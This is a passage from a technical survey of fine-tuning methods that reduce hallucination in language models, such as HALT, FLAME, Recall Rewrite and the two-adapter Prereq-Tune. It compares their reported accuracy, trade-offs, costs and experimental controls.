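Training only on known claims clearly gave the highest share of supported claims. But the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims were almost equally accurate, so the whole benefit appears somewhere between 50% and 100%. If each unfamiliar claim did the same amount of harm, the 50% model would fall about halfway between the 0% and 100% models.

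In the original answers, 79% of such claims were known, which is within that range. Standard SFT on these answers gave shares of 76.6% and 36.0%, no better than either mixed set. This suggests that a trainer has to remove nearly all of the unfamiliar claims to see much benefit. The comparison is loose because the original set also had more examples and no added refusals.

The refusals may explain the pattern. The model can learn to answer when it recalls the facts and refuse when it does not if every claim in the other answers is known. But if half of those claims are unknown, the training data contradicts that rule, as the randomly placed "I don't know" labels did in Kang and colleagues' experiment. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two models refused 13 and 4.

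Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they cut the refusals in the Recall Rewrite data from 302 to 100, the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%. On WildHalu it fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore seems to depend on the refusals as well as on removing unfamiliar claims. A trainer who uses the method should decide how many refusals to include instead of leaving the number to the rewriting model.

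The experiment was also limited to one base model and one dataset, and it tested no share of known claims between 50% and 100%. As that share fell, the answers became shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims to 13.8 and then 12.6, because there were fewer unknown claims to choose from.

### Why the model's own answers failed

FLAME did slightly worse than standard SFT in the comparison on Qwen 3 4B, although it was meant to keep unfamiliar facts out of the training answers. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model can write things it does not know. If it guesses that Kolbe was born in 1911, training on that answer encourages guessing just as training on the true year would, and the answer is also false. The base model may also have learned something false that it repeats consistently, and fine-tuning then reinforces it.

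Evidence Rewrite's results support this diagnosis. Like FLAME, it starts from the base model's own answers, but it removes the unsupported claims. This raised the share of true claims from FLAME's 73.0% to 80.1% on WildHalu and from 34.0% to 42.3% on biographies. Without the step that lengthens the answers, the shares were 79.2% and 37.8%, so most of the gain on WildHalu came from checking the claims. On biographies, lengthening the answers contributed about as much as checking the claims.

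Lin and colleagues had better results with FLAME on Llama 2 70B, a much larger model. In biographies, it raised the share of true claims from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average number of false claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while the number of true ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. On general prompts, a language model used as the rater slightly preferred FLAME's answers to those of the standard model, choosing them 51.2% of the time. FLAME did not raise the share of true claims on FAVA, a set of 141 prompts that require factual knowledge, where it was 54.4% with standard SFT and 54.2% with FLAME.

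Model size is one likely reason for the different outcomes. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B got 53.1% of its biographical claims right when shown five example biographies. Qwen 3 4B probably made more errors in the answers it wrote for its own training. Lin and colleagues also trained on ten answers per prompt, while Becker and colleagues used one. A fact the model knows should appear in most of the ten answers, while its guesses will vary, so the model trains on the known fact more often than on any single guess. Neither study tested these differences separately.

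Before adopting FLAME, a trainer can fact-check a sample of the base model's answers. If many of the claims are false, the method will probably help little without a further check.

### Keeping only what the model gets right

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) uses such a check and extends it to mathematics and code. The base model answers each prompt after seeing four solved examples. Another model splits the answer into statements or steps, and Llama3-405B compares them with a reference, such as a worked solution or, for a prompt about a person, that person's full Wikipedia article.

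In a biography, one false statement does not make the others false, so HALT deletes the false ones and keeps the rest. If no statement is correct, the training answer is "Unsure from here". In a calculation, each step depends on the previous ones, so HALT replaces everything from the first mistake onward with "Unsure from here".

For Kolbe, HALT would delete Dresden and 1911 and keep the statements that she was a German botanist, taught in Vienna and wrote the guide to mosses. If the reference biography has five facts and the fine-tuned model later gives only these three, its correctness is 100% because all three are true, and its completeness is 60% because it gives three of the five facts.

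A setting called α trades completeness for correctness. The base model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, and HALT ranks them from least to most correct. It then builds the training answer from the one in position

$$n^* = \lceil \alpha N \rceil.$$

With five answers, an α of 0.4 selects the second from the bottom and an α of 0.8 the fourth. A lower α therefore bases the training answer on one of the model's weaker attempts, which usually leaves fewer correct statements to keep. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the training answer at 0.4 contained only the date of his death. At 0.6 it also gave his approximate year of birth and described him as a Christian saint, and at 0.8 it added his feast day. (The researchers also report discarding the two least correct answers, which would move each choice up by one place, so anyone reproducing the method should check the ranking.)

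Choosing a weaker attempt also gives some protection against lucky guesses. If the base model names the right birth year in only one of five answers, a check against Wikipedia will accept that answer, even though the model does not reliably know the year. A low α makes that answer less likely to become the training answer but cannot rule it out, because the ranking depends on all the statements together.

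The main experiment trained one Llama3-70B model on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and coding, with α at 0.4. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. For completeness, the abstract of *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* gives 53% of the level achieved with standard fine-tuning, the introduction gives 51%, and the results section gives an average of 25%. The 25% is probably the absolute level, and the other two figures are probably relative to standard fine-tuning.

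On that reading, if full answers to a set of prompts would contain 100 statements, the standard model would give roughly 47 true statements and 45 false ones, and the HALT model about 25 true and 4 false. The HALT model would avoid most of the false statements but lose nearly half of the true ones. That may suit a medical reference tool, where an error can do more harm than an omission, but not a program for drafting text that someone will check anyway.

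Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain on biographies. For comparison, the researchers trained models on answers shortened to match the length of HALT's by cutting statements from the end at random. They combined correctness and completeness in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. For Llama3-70B on biographies, the score was 0.12 with random cuts, 0.26 with standard fine-tuning and 0.33 with HALT. On mathematics, medicine and coding, HALT scored within 0.03 of standard fine-tuning, so there it mainly traded completeness for correctness.

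Like FLAME, HALT depends on the base model's knowledge, since few statements are left to train on when the model gets almost nothing right. Before fine-tuning, 31% of the statements in Llama3-70B's biographies were correct, and 13% in Llama3-8B's. Both models had better F1 scores with HALT than with standard fine-tuning. For Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, only about 6% were correct, and HALT lowered the F1 score from 0.15 to 0.09 for Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.13 for Mistral.

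Replacing expert solutions with the model's own also reduced correctness in mathematics. Even when trained on the best of five attempts, Llama3-70B reached 76% correctness, compared with 81% after training on the original solutions. When a judge compared whole answers to 578 prompts, it preferred the HALT model about as often as the base model. This is weak evidence about general instruction following because all the prompts came from the four subjects in the training data.

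### What the rewritten data costs

Most of these methods need a second, stronger model to split, check or rewrite the answers. That model's mistakes end up in the training data, as the refused pizza puzzle shows. HALT's checker was fairly reliable on biographies, misjudging 0.27 statements out of an average of 9.6, but on code it misjudged 1.14 lines out of 7.9. HALT also needs a reference for every prompt. UNITcut and Recall Rewrite need no reference because they do not check whether claims are true. However, a false claim can pass through both if the base model has also learned it.

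Repeated sampling requires additional compute. HALT samples five full answers per prompt. Recall Rewrite sampled almost 400,000 short answers for the Open Assistant data, or about 115 per training answer. It also used gpt-5-mini to process about 50,000 tokens per training answer, nearly half of them to compare the base model's replies with the claims. UNITcut doesn't use repeated sampling.

*PRISM* (2026) changes the loss instead of rewriting the training answers. It adds terms to the loss that apply only to the words that carry facts, and these terms discourage the model from giving high probability to facts it has no support for. The trainer still has to identify the factual words.

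Rewritten data is also specific to one base model. Recall Rewrite removed about 500 fewer claims from the same set of answers for OLMo 3 7B than for Qwen 3 4B, so a trainer who moves to a newer model has to test the claims again. The list of claims and the questions about them can be reused because they do not depend on the base model. At Becker and colleagues' prices, producing them accounts for about $30 of the $44 spent on gpt-5-mini, so preparing the data for a second model would cost about $14 in gpt-5-mini calls. FLAME and HALT offer no comparable saving because the base model writes their starting answers.

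## Teaching the facts first: two-stage training

The rewriting methods cut Marta Kolbe's birth year from the training answer because the base model could not recall it. A trainer can instead keep the answer and teach the model her birth year first, so that the fact is familiar when the model learns to imitate the answer. Liu and colleagues built their method, Prereq-Tune, on this idea. At the end, the trainer discards the newly taught facts and keeps only the answering skill.

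### Two adapters, trained in turn

Prereq-Tune starts from a base model and a set of prompts with training answers:

1. The trainer lists the facts that the training answers contain, writes each as a plain statement in several wordings, and trains a LoRA adapter on the statements. This is the knowledge adapter.
2. The trainer freezes the knowledge adapter, adds a second adapter on top, and trains only the second one on the prompts and training answers. This is the skill adapter.
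3. The trainer removes the knowledge adapter. The finished model is the base model plus the skill adapter.

The first step solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{know}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}};\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{know}})$$

and the second solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}).$$

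Here $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights, which never change, and $\Delta\theta_{\text{know}}$ and $\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}$ are what the two adapters add to them. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{know}}$ is the set of statements, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the set of prompts and training answers for the task $\mathcal{T}$, such as writing biographies. $\mathcal{L}$ is the next-token loss on the statements, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the loss on the task, which for biographies is the next-token loss on the training answers. Each step adjusts only the weights shown under its "min". After training, the model is used with the weights $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}$.

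Shiyu's Lab released its biography model, *Prereq-Tune_bio*, as one 336 MB adapter file and its settings. Anyone who has the base model can use it without the knowledge adapters.

### Why guessing no longer pays

In standard SFT, a model learns the form of an answer before it learns unfamiliar facts. Liu and colleagues consider this a likely cause of hallucination, because until the model learns the facts, it can lower the loss most easily by giving a plausible detail, such as a year.

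Teaching the facts first closes the gap. In the invented training set of birth years spread evenly over a century, a blind guess has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If the knowledge adapter has already taught the model these years well enough for it to give the correct one a probability of 0.95, recalling the year has a loss of about 0.05, so training strongly favours recall over guessing. Storing the year again in the skill adapter would also barely reduce the loss.

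This protection depends on how well the first step works. If the knowledge adapter has learned 80% of the facts, training the skill adapter on the other 20% still rewards guessing. It therefore makes sense to test the model on the facts, with the knowledge adapter attached, before training the skill adapter.

The first step itself trains the model on unfamiliar facts, so it can have the same side effects as any such training. Zucchet and colleagues mixed old facts into the new data, but this only partly prevented the loss of old knowledge. Prereq-Tune confines the damage to the knowledge adapter, and removing that adapter restores the base model's weights exactly.

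Liu and colleagues also tried training a single adapter on a mixture of the statements and the training answers. It answered 40.7% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 46.4% for standard SFT and 47.9% for Prereq-Tune. Because the single adapter learns the facts alongside the answers and keeps them afterwards, this comparison can't show whether teaching the facts first matters more than removing them later.

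### Removing the knowledge adapter

The skill adapter has mostly or only worked with a knowledge adapter in place, so it may not work without one. Pre-training texts mention Alan Turing in many different contexts, while a knowledge adapter learns its facts from a few rewordings and stores them in a small set of added weights. The skill adapter might depend on a signal that only the knowledge adapter produces. Without that signal, it might fail to use the base model's information about Turing and go back to giving a plausible year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap between training and use. They have no theoretical argument that the skill will carry over, but it did in their experiments.

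For short questions, they reduced the gap by also training the skill adapter without the knowledge adapter:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}^{\text{real}})$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}^{\text{real}}$ contains only the examples about real people and things, and $\alpha$ sets their weight. The added term is standard SFT, so it again rewards guessing wherever the base model doesn't know the real answer. A trainer could avoid this by using only facts that the base model can recall, but would have to test which ones those are.

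The basic method also doesn't cover a common situation in use, where a question calls for a fact the model lacks. If the knowledge adapter has learned its facts, every training question has a stored answer, so the skill adapter gets no practice at leaving out missing facts.

### One invented person, several sets of facts

A second version of the method provides that practice. The trainer invents a set of people and prepares $K$ pairs of datasets about them, each pair with a different selection of facts. Every knowledge dataset gets its own adapter:

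$$\min_{\Delta\theta^{(k)}_{\text{know}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta^{(k)}_{\text{know}};\, \mathcal{D}^{(k)}_{\text{know}}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

The trainer then trains one skill adapter to work with all of them:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta^{(k)}_{\text{know}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\, \mathcal{D}^{(k)}_{\mathcal{T}})$$

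The superscript $(k)$ marks the version. The prompts are the same in every version, but each training answer contains only the facts in the matching knowledge dataset.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented person called Avery Linwood. The first knowledge dataset contains only Linwood's birth year and the second only the birthplace. With 1961 and Toronto as made-up values, the data looks like this:

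| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement for the knowledge adapter | Avery Linwood was born in 1961. | Avery Linwood was born in Toronto. |
| Prompt | Generate a biography for Avery Linwood. | Generate a biography for Avery Linwood. |
| Training answer | Gives only the birth year | Gives only the birthplace |

The first stage trains one knowledge adapter on rewordings of the statement about 1961 and another on rewordings of the statement about Toronto. Each step of the second stage attaches one of them at random and trains the skill adapter to produce the biography with the birth year if the 1961 adapter is attached, or the one with the birthplace if the Toronto adapter is attached.

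Because the prompt is the same both times, only the attached adapter shows which answer is correct. A skill adapter that memorised both biographies but did not use the attached adapter could at best give each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) per biography. With five versions and five different answers, the loss would be at least ln 5 (about 1.61). Using the facts in the attached adapter can bring the loss close to zero. The skill adapter also learns to leave things out, since mentioning 1961 raises the loss whenever the second adapter is attached.

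After training, the trainer removes both knowledge adapters, so the model can use only what it learned in pre-training when it writes a biography of Alan Turing. If the skill has carried over, the biography will include what the base model has stored about Turing and nothing else. The model should no longer be able to give Linwood's birth year or birthplace, because those facts were in the removed adapters.

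In the biography data, all versions of a person's biography describe the same invented life. They include different facts but never contradict each other, so Linwood would not be born in 1961 in one version and 1974 in another. Contradictory versions would make memorising individual facts less useful, but Liu and colleagues used them only to test a finished skill adapter.

The people in the training facts must be invented, so that the model can't know a fact that is absent from the attached adapter. If the trainer used Alan Turing in place of Avery Linwood and left his birth year out of the second version, the base model would still know the year from pre-training, and the training answer would teach it to withhold a fact it knows. With a less famous person, the trainer could not tell whether an example teaches the model to withhold a known fact or to omit a missing one.

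This restriction applies only to the version with several sets of facts. The basic method can use real training answers, because the knowledge adapter supplies every fact in them whether or not the base model already had it.

### Building the data

When the training answers already exist, the trainer derives statements from them. GPT-4 splits a biography into statements such as "John Estes was born in 1987". PopQA is simpler because its questions follow 16 templates. GPT-4 turns each template into a statement pattern, such as "{subject} was directed by {object}", and rewords it 15 times, which gives about 240 patterns to fill in regardless of the number of questions. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 splits the written reasoning into statements.

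With invented facts, the trainer can work the other way, from statements up to answers. Liu and colleagues combined the two directions for biographies:

1. GPT-4 reads a real person's Wikipedia biography and writes one with a similar structure about a person who doesn't exist.
2. The trainer discards every invented person whose name matches a Wikipedia entry.
3. GPT-4 splits each remaining biography into statements that each contain a single fact.
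4. For each version, a program picks at random how many statements to include and then which ones.
5. GPT-4 rewords each chosen statement 15 times for the knowledge dataset.
6. GPT-4 writes a training answer that includes all the chosen facts and nothing else.

The last instruction matters because any detail GPT-4 adds on its own would bring an unfamiliar fact back into the training answer. A trainer can check for added details by splitting the finished answers into claims and comparing them with the statements.

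The biography set has 397 invented people in five versions, which makes 1,985 training answers. In an early draft, Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.5 sentences per person in each version. With 15 rewordings, the knowledge adapter for one version therefore trains on about 100 sentences per person, or more if some sentences contain several facts. For PopQA, they used one version with 20,000 invented subjects, along with 10,613 real questions.

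The rewordings are meant to make the facts usable in answers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it, whatever fine-tuning follows. A later part of the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), summarises the experiment. The researchers pre-trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when each person had one biography, and over 96% when each had five in different wordings with the sentences shuffled. If a knowledge adapter can only recite its statements, the skill adapter still can't use the facts, and its training again encourages guessing.

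The name filter is imperfect because many people who appear in pre-training data have no Wikipedia page. Liu and colleagues also tried filtering names by how often they occurred in a public pre-training corpus, and got similar results. If a name happens to match a real person's, this probably does little harm, because the facts attached to it are still invented.

### Settings

The appendices describe the settings in detail but compare alternatives for only some of them. Accuracy in the table means the share of true claims for biographies and the share of correct answers for PopQA.

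| Choice | What the researchers used | What they report about alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of versions | Five for biographies and medical topics, one for short questions | No comparison |
| Rewordings | 15 per statement, 5 per passage | Varied (15, 6 or 1) only to teach the model to express uncertainty |
| Form of the facts | Separate adapters for statements and for short passages | Biographies: 45.3% with both, 39.8% with passages, 38.8% with statements. PopQA: 47.9%, 47.1% and 47.6% |
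| Splitting biographies | Single facts, split by GPT-4 | Better than using whole sentences as statements |
| Adapter rank | Best of 32, 64 and 128 for long answers; best of 16, 32 and 64 for short ones | No results for individual ranks |
| Passes through the data | Best of several values from 5 to 80 for long answers; 3, 4 or 5 for short ones | No results for individual values |
| Model that writes the data | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave similar results on biographies |

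Using both statements and passages made the largest difference in these comparisons, at least for biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that adapters trained on the two forms store facts differently, so training the skill adapter with both makes it less dependent on one kind of storage. That would also help explain why the skill carries over to the base model, which stores its facts in a third way.

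The gain requires more training, since five versions in two forms need ten knowledge adapters for the biographies. The researchers did not compare different numbers of versions, so a trainer with a small budget could start with two or three and check whether adding more helps.

### When the facts are meant to stay

A company that wants its model to know its products usually uses continued pre-training, in which the model trains on documents containing the facts before SFT. Becker and colleagues consider continued pre-training, or retrieving documents at the time of use, better than SFT for adding knowledge, because a model needs many examples to learn a fact reliably and fine-tuning sets are comparatively small.

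Dang and colleagues' biography experiments show the benefit of teaching the facts first. On questions of the same type, the model was at least twice as accurate after fine-tuning on people covered in its earlier training as after fine-tuning on people who were not.

Training on documents doesn't guarantee that the model can use the facts in them, however. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested this with Wikipedia articles on films from 2023, which were mostly new to Llama 2. They trained the model on the articles until it could predict almost every token, then asked questions about 256 of them. For the fine-tuning stage they used questions about other films. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

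| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Documents, then questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Documents and questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Questions, then documents | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Questions with their documents, then new documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

After the standard training on documents and then questions, the smaller model still failed on about 70% of the questions, partly because of how documents present facts. An article on *Oppenheimer* says that Jennifer Lame handled the editing, but that sentence doesn't name the film. The short statements in Prereq-Tune avoid this problem because each one names its subject.

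The best results came from training on questions before the new documents. Adding a round of questions alone at the start raised the smaller model's score further, from 45.4% to 48.1%. This order is the reverse of teaching the facts first because the method has a different aim. Jiang and colleagues wanted the model to absorb more from later documents, and they argue that it does so better once it has learned how people will ask for the facts. Their early questions were about films that the model mostly knew nothing about, so this order may also teach it to guess. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the scores measure only how well answers match the reference. Anyone who uses this order should therefore test for guessing by asking the model about films that appear in none of the documents.

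Continued pre-training also changes the base model permanently. Jiang and colleagues found that training more intensively on the documents improved answers about them but made the model forget older knowledge. With Prereq-Tune, the trainer can undo such forgetting by removing the knowledge adapter, but this also removes the new facts.

### Gradual Learning

Another way to order the training is to begin with facts that the model half knows and see whether others come within reach. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, based their method on the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that MaybeKnown facts make the best training examples. It uses the SliCK categories, with a more lenient rule that accepts any reply containing the correct answer:

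1. Sort the training questions into the four categories and fine-tune the model on the MaybeKnown ones.
2. When accuracy stops rising, sort all the training questions again.
3. Fine-tune on the questions that are now MaybeKnown, at half the learning rate. In each pass, add a fresh random 20% of the questions that are now HighlyKnown, to limit forgetting.

The second sorting identifies facts that have moved in either direction. After the first stage, Qwen2-7B always gave the right greedy answer to 3,618 of the 97,841 questions that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown, although it had trained on none of them. Another 6,821 (7.0%) had become MaybeKnown, but much of this may be chance. When Li and colleagues sorted the questions twice without training in between, about 5% of this group moved to MaybeKnown and none to HighlyKnown.

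The first stage also caused 3,192 of the 34,426 questions that had been HighlyKnown to drop to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. For Llama 3 8B, only 381 of 34,739 dropped.

The second stage produced small gains. Qwen2-7B's test accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% in the first stage and to 33.8% in the second. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 31.6% to 39.2% and then to 39.6%. Further rounds brought no improvement. For each stage, Li and colleagues report the test accuracy from the epoch where it was highest. This slightly favours the second stage, because the extra epochs give the model more chances to reach a high score.

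The paper's abstract reports that the method increases the knowledge acquired by 24%, but that figure is relative to the gain from the first stage. The first stage raised the number of HighlyKnown training questions by 15,533, and the second added another 3,732. This second gain increased the total number of HighlyKnown questions by only 7.5%.

To find the source of the improvement, the researchers varied Qwen2-7B's second-stage data. Leaving out the facts that had risen from WeaklyKnown gave 33.2%, and leaving out those that had fallen from HighlyKnown gave 33.3%. Including both gave 33.6%, and adding the sample of HighlyKnown facts gave the full 33.8%. Repairing forgotten facts therefore seems to have helped about as much as adding newly accessible ones.

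Gradual Learning is a cautious way to use more of a training set, but it teaches the model few unfamiliar facts. After both stages, 97,185 training questions were still WeaklyKnown or Unknown, only 656 fewer than at the start. If the training answers have to contain the facts these questions ask for, the trainer still needs to teach them separately.

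## Results of two-stage training

Liu and colleagues tested Prereq-Tune mainly on Llama-3-8B, with three tasks: writing biographies, summarising diseases and medicines, and answering short PopQA questions such as who directed *Breaking Bad*. It gave the most accurate answers on all three. The gain over standard SFT was 12.6 percentage points on biographies, 4.4 on medical summaries and only 1.5 on short questions.

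### The main comparison

Standard SFT trained on the opening sections of Wikipedia pages about 397 people and 449 medical subjects, and on real answers to 10,613 PopQA questions. Prereq-Tune trained only on invented subjects for biographies and medical summaries, and on both real and invented subjects for PopQA. The tests covered 183 people, 200 medical subjects and 2,152 PopQA questions, and no test subject appeared in the training data.

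The researchers scored the long answers with FActScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and has a language model check each one against Wikipedia. Some models had scored well by adding vague praise, such as "She continues to influence and inspire new generations", so the researchers removed such claims before scoring. PopQA answers had to match the reference exactly.

They also trained models with four existing methods:

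- "Familiar examples only" is standard SFT on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more than 1,000 views a month. For PopQA, it keeps only questions that the base model can answer.
- FLAME trains on the base model's own answers, here five per subject.
- FactTune, from Tian and colleagues, scores those five answers with FActScore and then applies DPO to pairs of them.
- Reinforcement learning, in Kang and colleagues' version, rewards the model according to a second model trained on the same scores.

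The table gives the percentage of true claims in long answers, the percentage of correct PopQA answers, and the average number of claims in each kind of long answer. The two rows above Prereq-Tune are controls.

| Training | Biographies, true | Medical, true | PopQA, correct | Claims per biography | Claims per medical summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 32.70 | 69.94 | 46.42 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
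| Familiar examples only | 41.16 | 65.92 | 45.31 | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| FLAME | 30.32 | 67.92 | – | 18.2 | 9.8 |
| FactTune | 31.93 | 69.13 | – | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.20 | 70.03 | – | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| SFT on GPT-4 paraphrases | 34.75 | 67.98 | – | 19.7 | 9.0 |
| SFT on the invented data | 15.44 | 64.44 | 44.98 | 20.6 | 8.9 |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.30 | 74.35 | 47.91 | 16.0 | 9.1 |

Prereq-Tune's biographies were shorter than those from standard SFT, and shorter biographies tended to be more accurate whatever the method. To separate the effect of length from that of the method, the researchers varied the length of the training answers, producing models that wrote about 10 to 20 claims per biography. Prereq-Tune was the most accurate at every length, so brevity does not explain the whole gain.

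The simplest method, dropping little-known people from the training set, came closest to Prereq-Tune on biographies, with two thirds of its gain and no extra adapters. On medical summaries, however, the same filter lowered accuracy by four points, perhaps because it left too few examples, while Prereq-Tune raised accuracy by more than four.

FactTune and reinforcement learning did about as well as standard SFT, although both trained on scores from the program used to evaluate them. This is surprising because Lin and colleagues got a clear gain from using DPO in a similar way on Llama 2 7B. Both methods might do better with other settings, so the table is weak evidence against them. Reinforcement learning also scored higher in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but their model made only 2.7 claims per biography.

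### Why the gain on short questions is so small

The 1.5-point difference on PopQA comes to 32 of the 2,152 questions. Each score has a sampling error of about one point, and the researchers report no repeated runs, so chance could account for much of the difference. They had also reworded or removed ambiguous questions, such as one about a town called Oxford in Ohio. On the original questions, the gain was 0.6 points, from 36.90% to 37.50%.

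Accuracy also limits the possible gain because it gives no credit for abstaining. A method that only stopped a model from inventing answers would not raise its score. Without its knowledge adapters, the Prereq-Tune model can outperform standard SFT only on facts that the base model has stored but the SFT model fails to produce.

Results were similarly uneven on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions. On comparison questions, such as whether Pablo Trapero or Aleksander Ford was born first, accuracy rose from 61.75% to 65.02%. Other questions require the model to find a linking fact. For example, to name the county where a band recorded an album, the model must first identify the village. Accuracy on these questions rose only from 25.99% to 26.22%.

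### Two controls for the invented data

Because GPT-4 wrote the invented biographies, the gain might come from imitating a stronger model. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the real Wikipedia answers and used the paraphrases for standard SFT. Compared with SFT on the original text, accuracy was two points higher on biographies (34.75%) and two points lower on medical summaries (67.98%). GPT-4's writing therefore explains little of the gain.

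The paraphrases do not control for omitted facts, because each invented answer contains only a random selection of facts about its subject, while a paraphrase keeps all of them. A further control could delete facts at random from the real answers.

The other control used the same invented data and training settings as Prereq-Tune but skipped the first stage. Without a knowledge adapter to supply the facts, every training biography was full of claims unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy on real people was 15.44%, less than half that of standard SFT on real biographies. Adding the first stage, with the same data, raised accuracy by 30 points.

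That comparison may exaggerate the harm. The researchers chose the settings to suit Prereq-Tune, and a shorter run might have damaged the control model less. The control's losses were also much smaller on the other tasks. It scored 5.5 points below standard SFT on real data in medical summaries and 1.4 points below it on PopQA.

The next table compares training on real data, on invented data and on both. The second row covers people whose Wikipedia pages have few readers.

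| Test | SFT, real | SFT, invented | Prereq-Tune, invented | Prereq-Tune, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 32.70 | 15.44 | 45.30 | 45.59 |
| Biographies of little-known people | 16.80 | 8.74 | 22.97 | 25.16 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | 61.75 | 51.96 | 58.02 | 65.02 |
| HotpotQA, linking facts | 25.99 | 10.27 | 20.93 | 26.22 |

For biographies, adding real people to the invented ones made almost no difference, so the training didn't need real data. For HotpotQA, Prereq-Tune trained on invented data alone did worse than standard SFT trained on real data, and did better only when trained on both kinds.

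Adding more invented data raised accuracy when the model had knowledge adapters from the first stage and lowered it otherwise. Liu and colleagues tried up to 20,000 invented PopQA questions and between 200 and 800 invented people. The changes on PopQA were small, with all results between roughly 45% and 48%.

### Whether answers follow the attached adapter

The skill adapter is meant to draw on whatever facts the rest of the model has stored, but higher accuracy does not show that it does. To test this directly, the researchers trained two new knowledge adapters on contradictory facts about the same invented people. For example, Mira Telka is an astrophysicist in one set of facts and an architect in the other. The researchers attached each knowledge adapter in turn to the finished PopQA skill adapter, which had never been trained with these people or adapters, and asked short questions.

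| Adapters attached | Answers matching version 1 | Answers matching version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge adapter 1 and skill adapter | 94.83% | 6.90% |
| Knowledge adapter 2 and skill adapter | 13.22% | 95.40% |
| Skill adapter alone | 15.52% | 5.17% |
| None (standard SFT on real data) | 14.94% | 5.17% |

Swapping the knowledge adapter changed nearly all the answers to match the new adapter. The model probably ignored the attached adapter on only a few per cent of the questions, fewer than the 13.22% in the second row. The two figures in that row add up to 108.62%, so for at least 8.6% of the questions, one answer must have counted as correct under both versions.

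In the third row, the model had no knowledge adapter attached and so could not know anything about these people, yet it matched version 1 as often as the standard model did. It was evidently still guessing, and some of its guesses were right. Teaching the facts first did not by itself stop the model from answering questions about people it knew nothing about, though the researchers had not trained it to abstain in this experiment.

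The test also used only invented people, about whom the base model had no competing information. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if an adapter contradicted a fact from pre-training, as it would when correcting an outdated fact such as the name of a head of government.

### Whether training facts leak into the skill adapter

The skill adapter trains on every answer, so it could memorise some of the facts in them. If it did, the finished model would contain information about people who don't exist. To test for this, Liu and colleagues removed the knowledge adapters and asked the model about the invented subjects from the training data. For biographies, they measured how many of the names in each invented life story, such as names of places or employers, the model reproduced.

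| Model | PopQA facts, Llama-3-8B | Biography names, Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA facts, Qwen2.5 14B | Biography names, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the invented data | 58.01% | 32.63% | 52.50% | 31.21% |
| Prereq-Tune, skill adapter only | 3.99% | 10.79% | 11.98% | 12.41% |
| SFT on real data only | 3.93% | 10.28% | 10.33% | 10.56% |

The bottom row shows how often a model gets these facts right by luck. For Llama, the skill adapter did almost no better than that, while SFT on the invented data taught the model more than half of the PopQA facts. For Qwen, the skill adapter beat the luck rate by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 1.9 on biographies, so it may have learned a few of those facts, though far fewer than with SFT.

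Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could let a trainer use private data, such as medical records, to teach only the skill of answering, though they advise care with sensitive information. The results are too weak to rely on for this, because a fact can become much more probable without becoming the model's first answer, and a determined attacker could look for such changes.

### Why the invented names did so little harm

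In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with places such as Bergadena, fine-tuning on 10,000 invented names that resembled real ones lowered the score on known facts by 10.3 points. Prereq-Tune trained on 20,000 invented PopQA subjects and did slightly better than standard SFT, so the number of facts cannot explain the difference. The use of adapters alone cannot explain it either, because most of the forgetting remained when Kaplan and colleagues tried ordinary LoRA.

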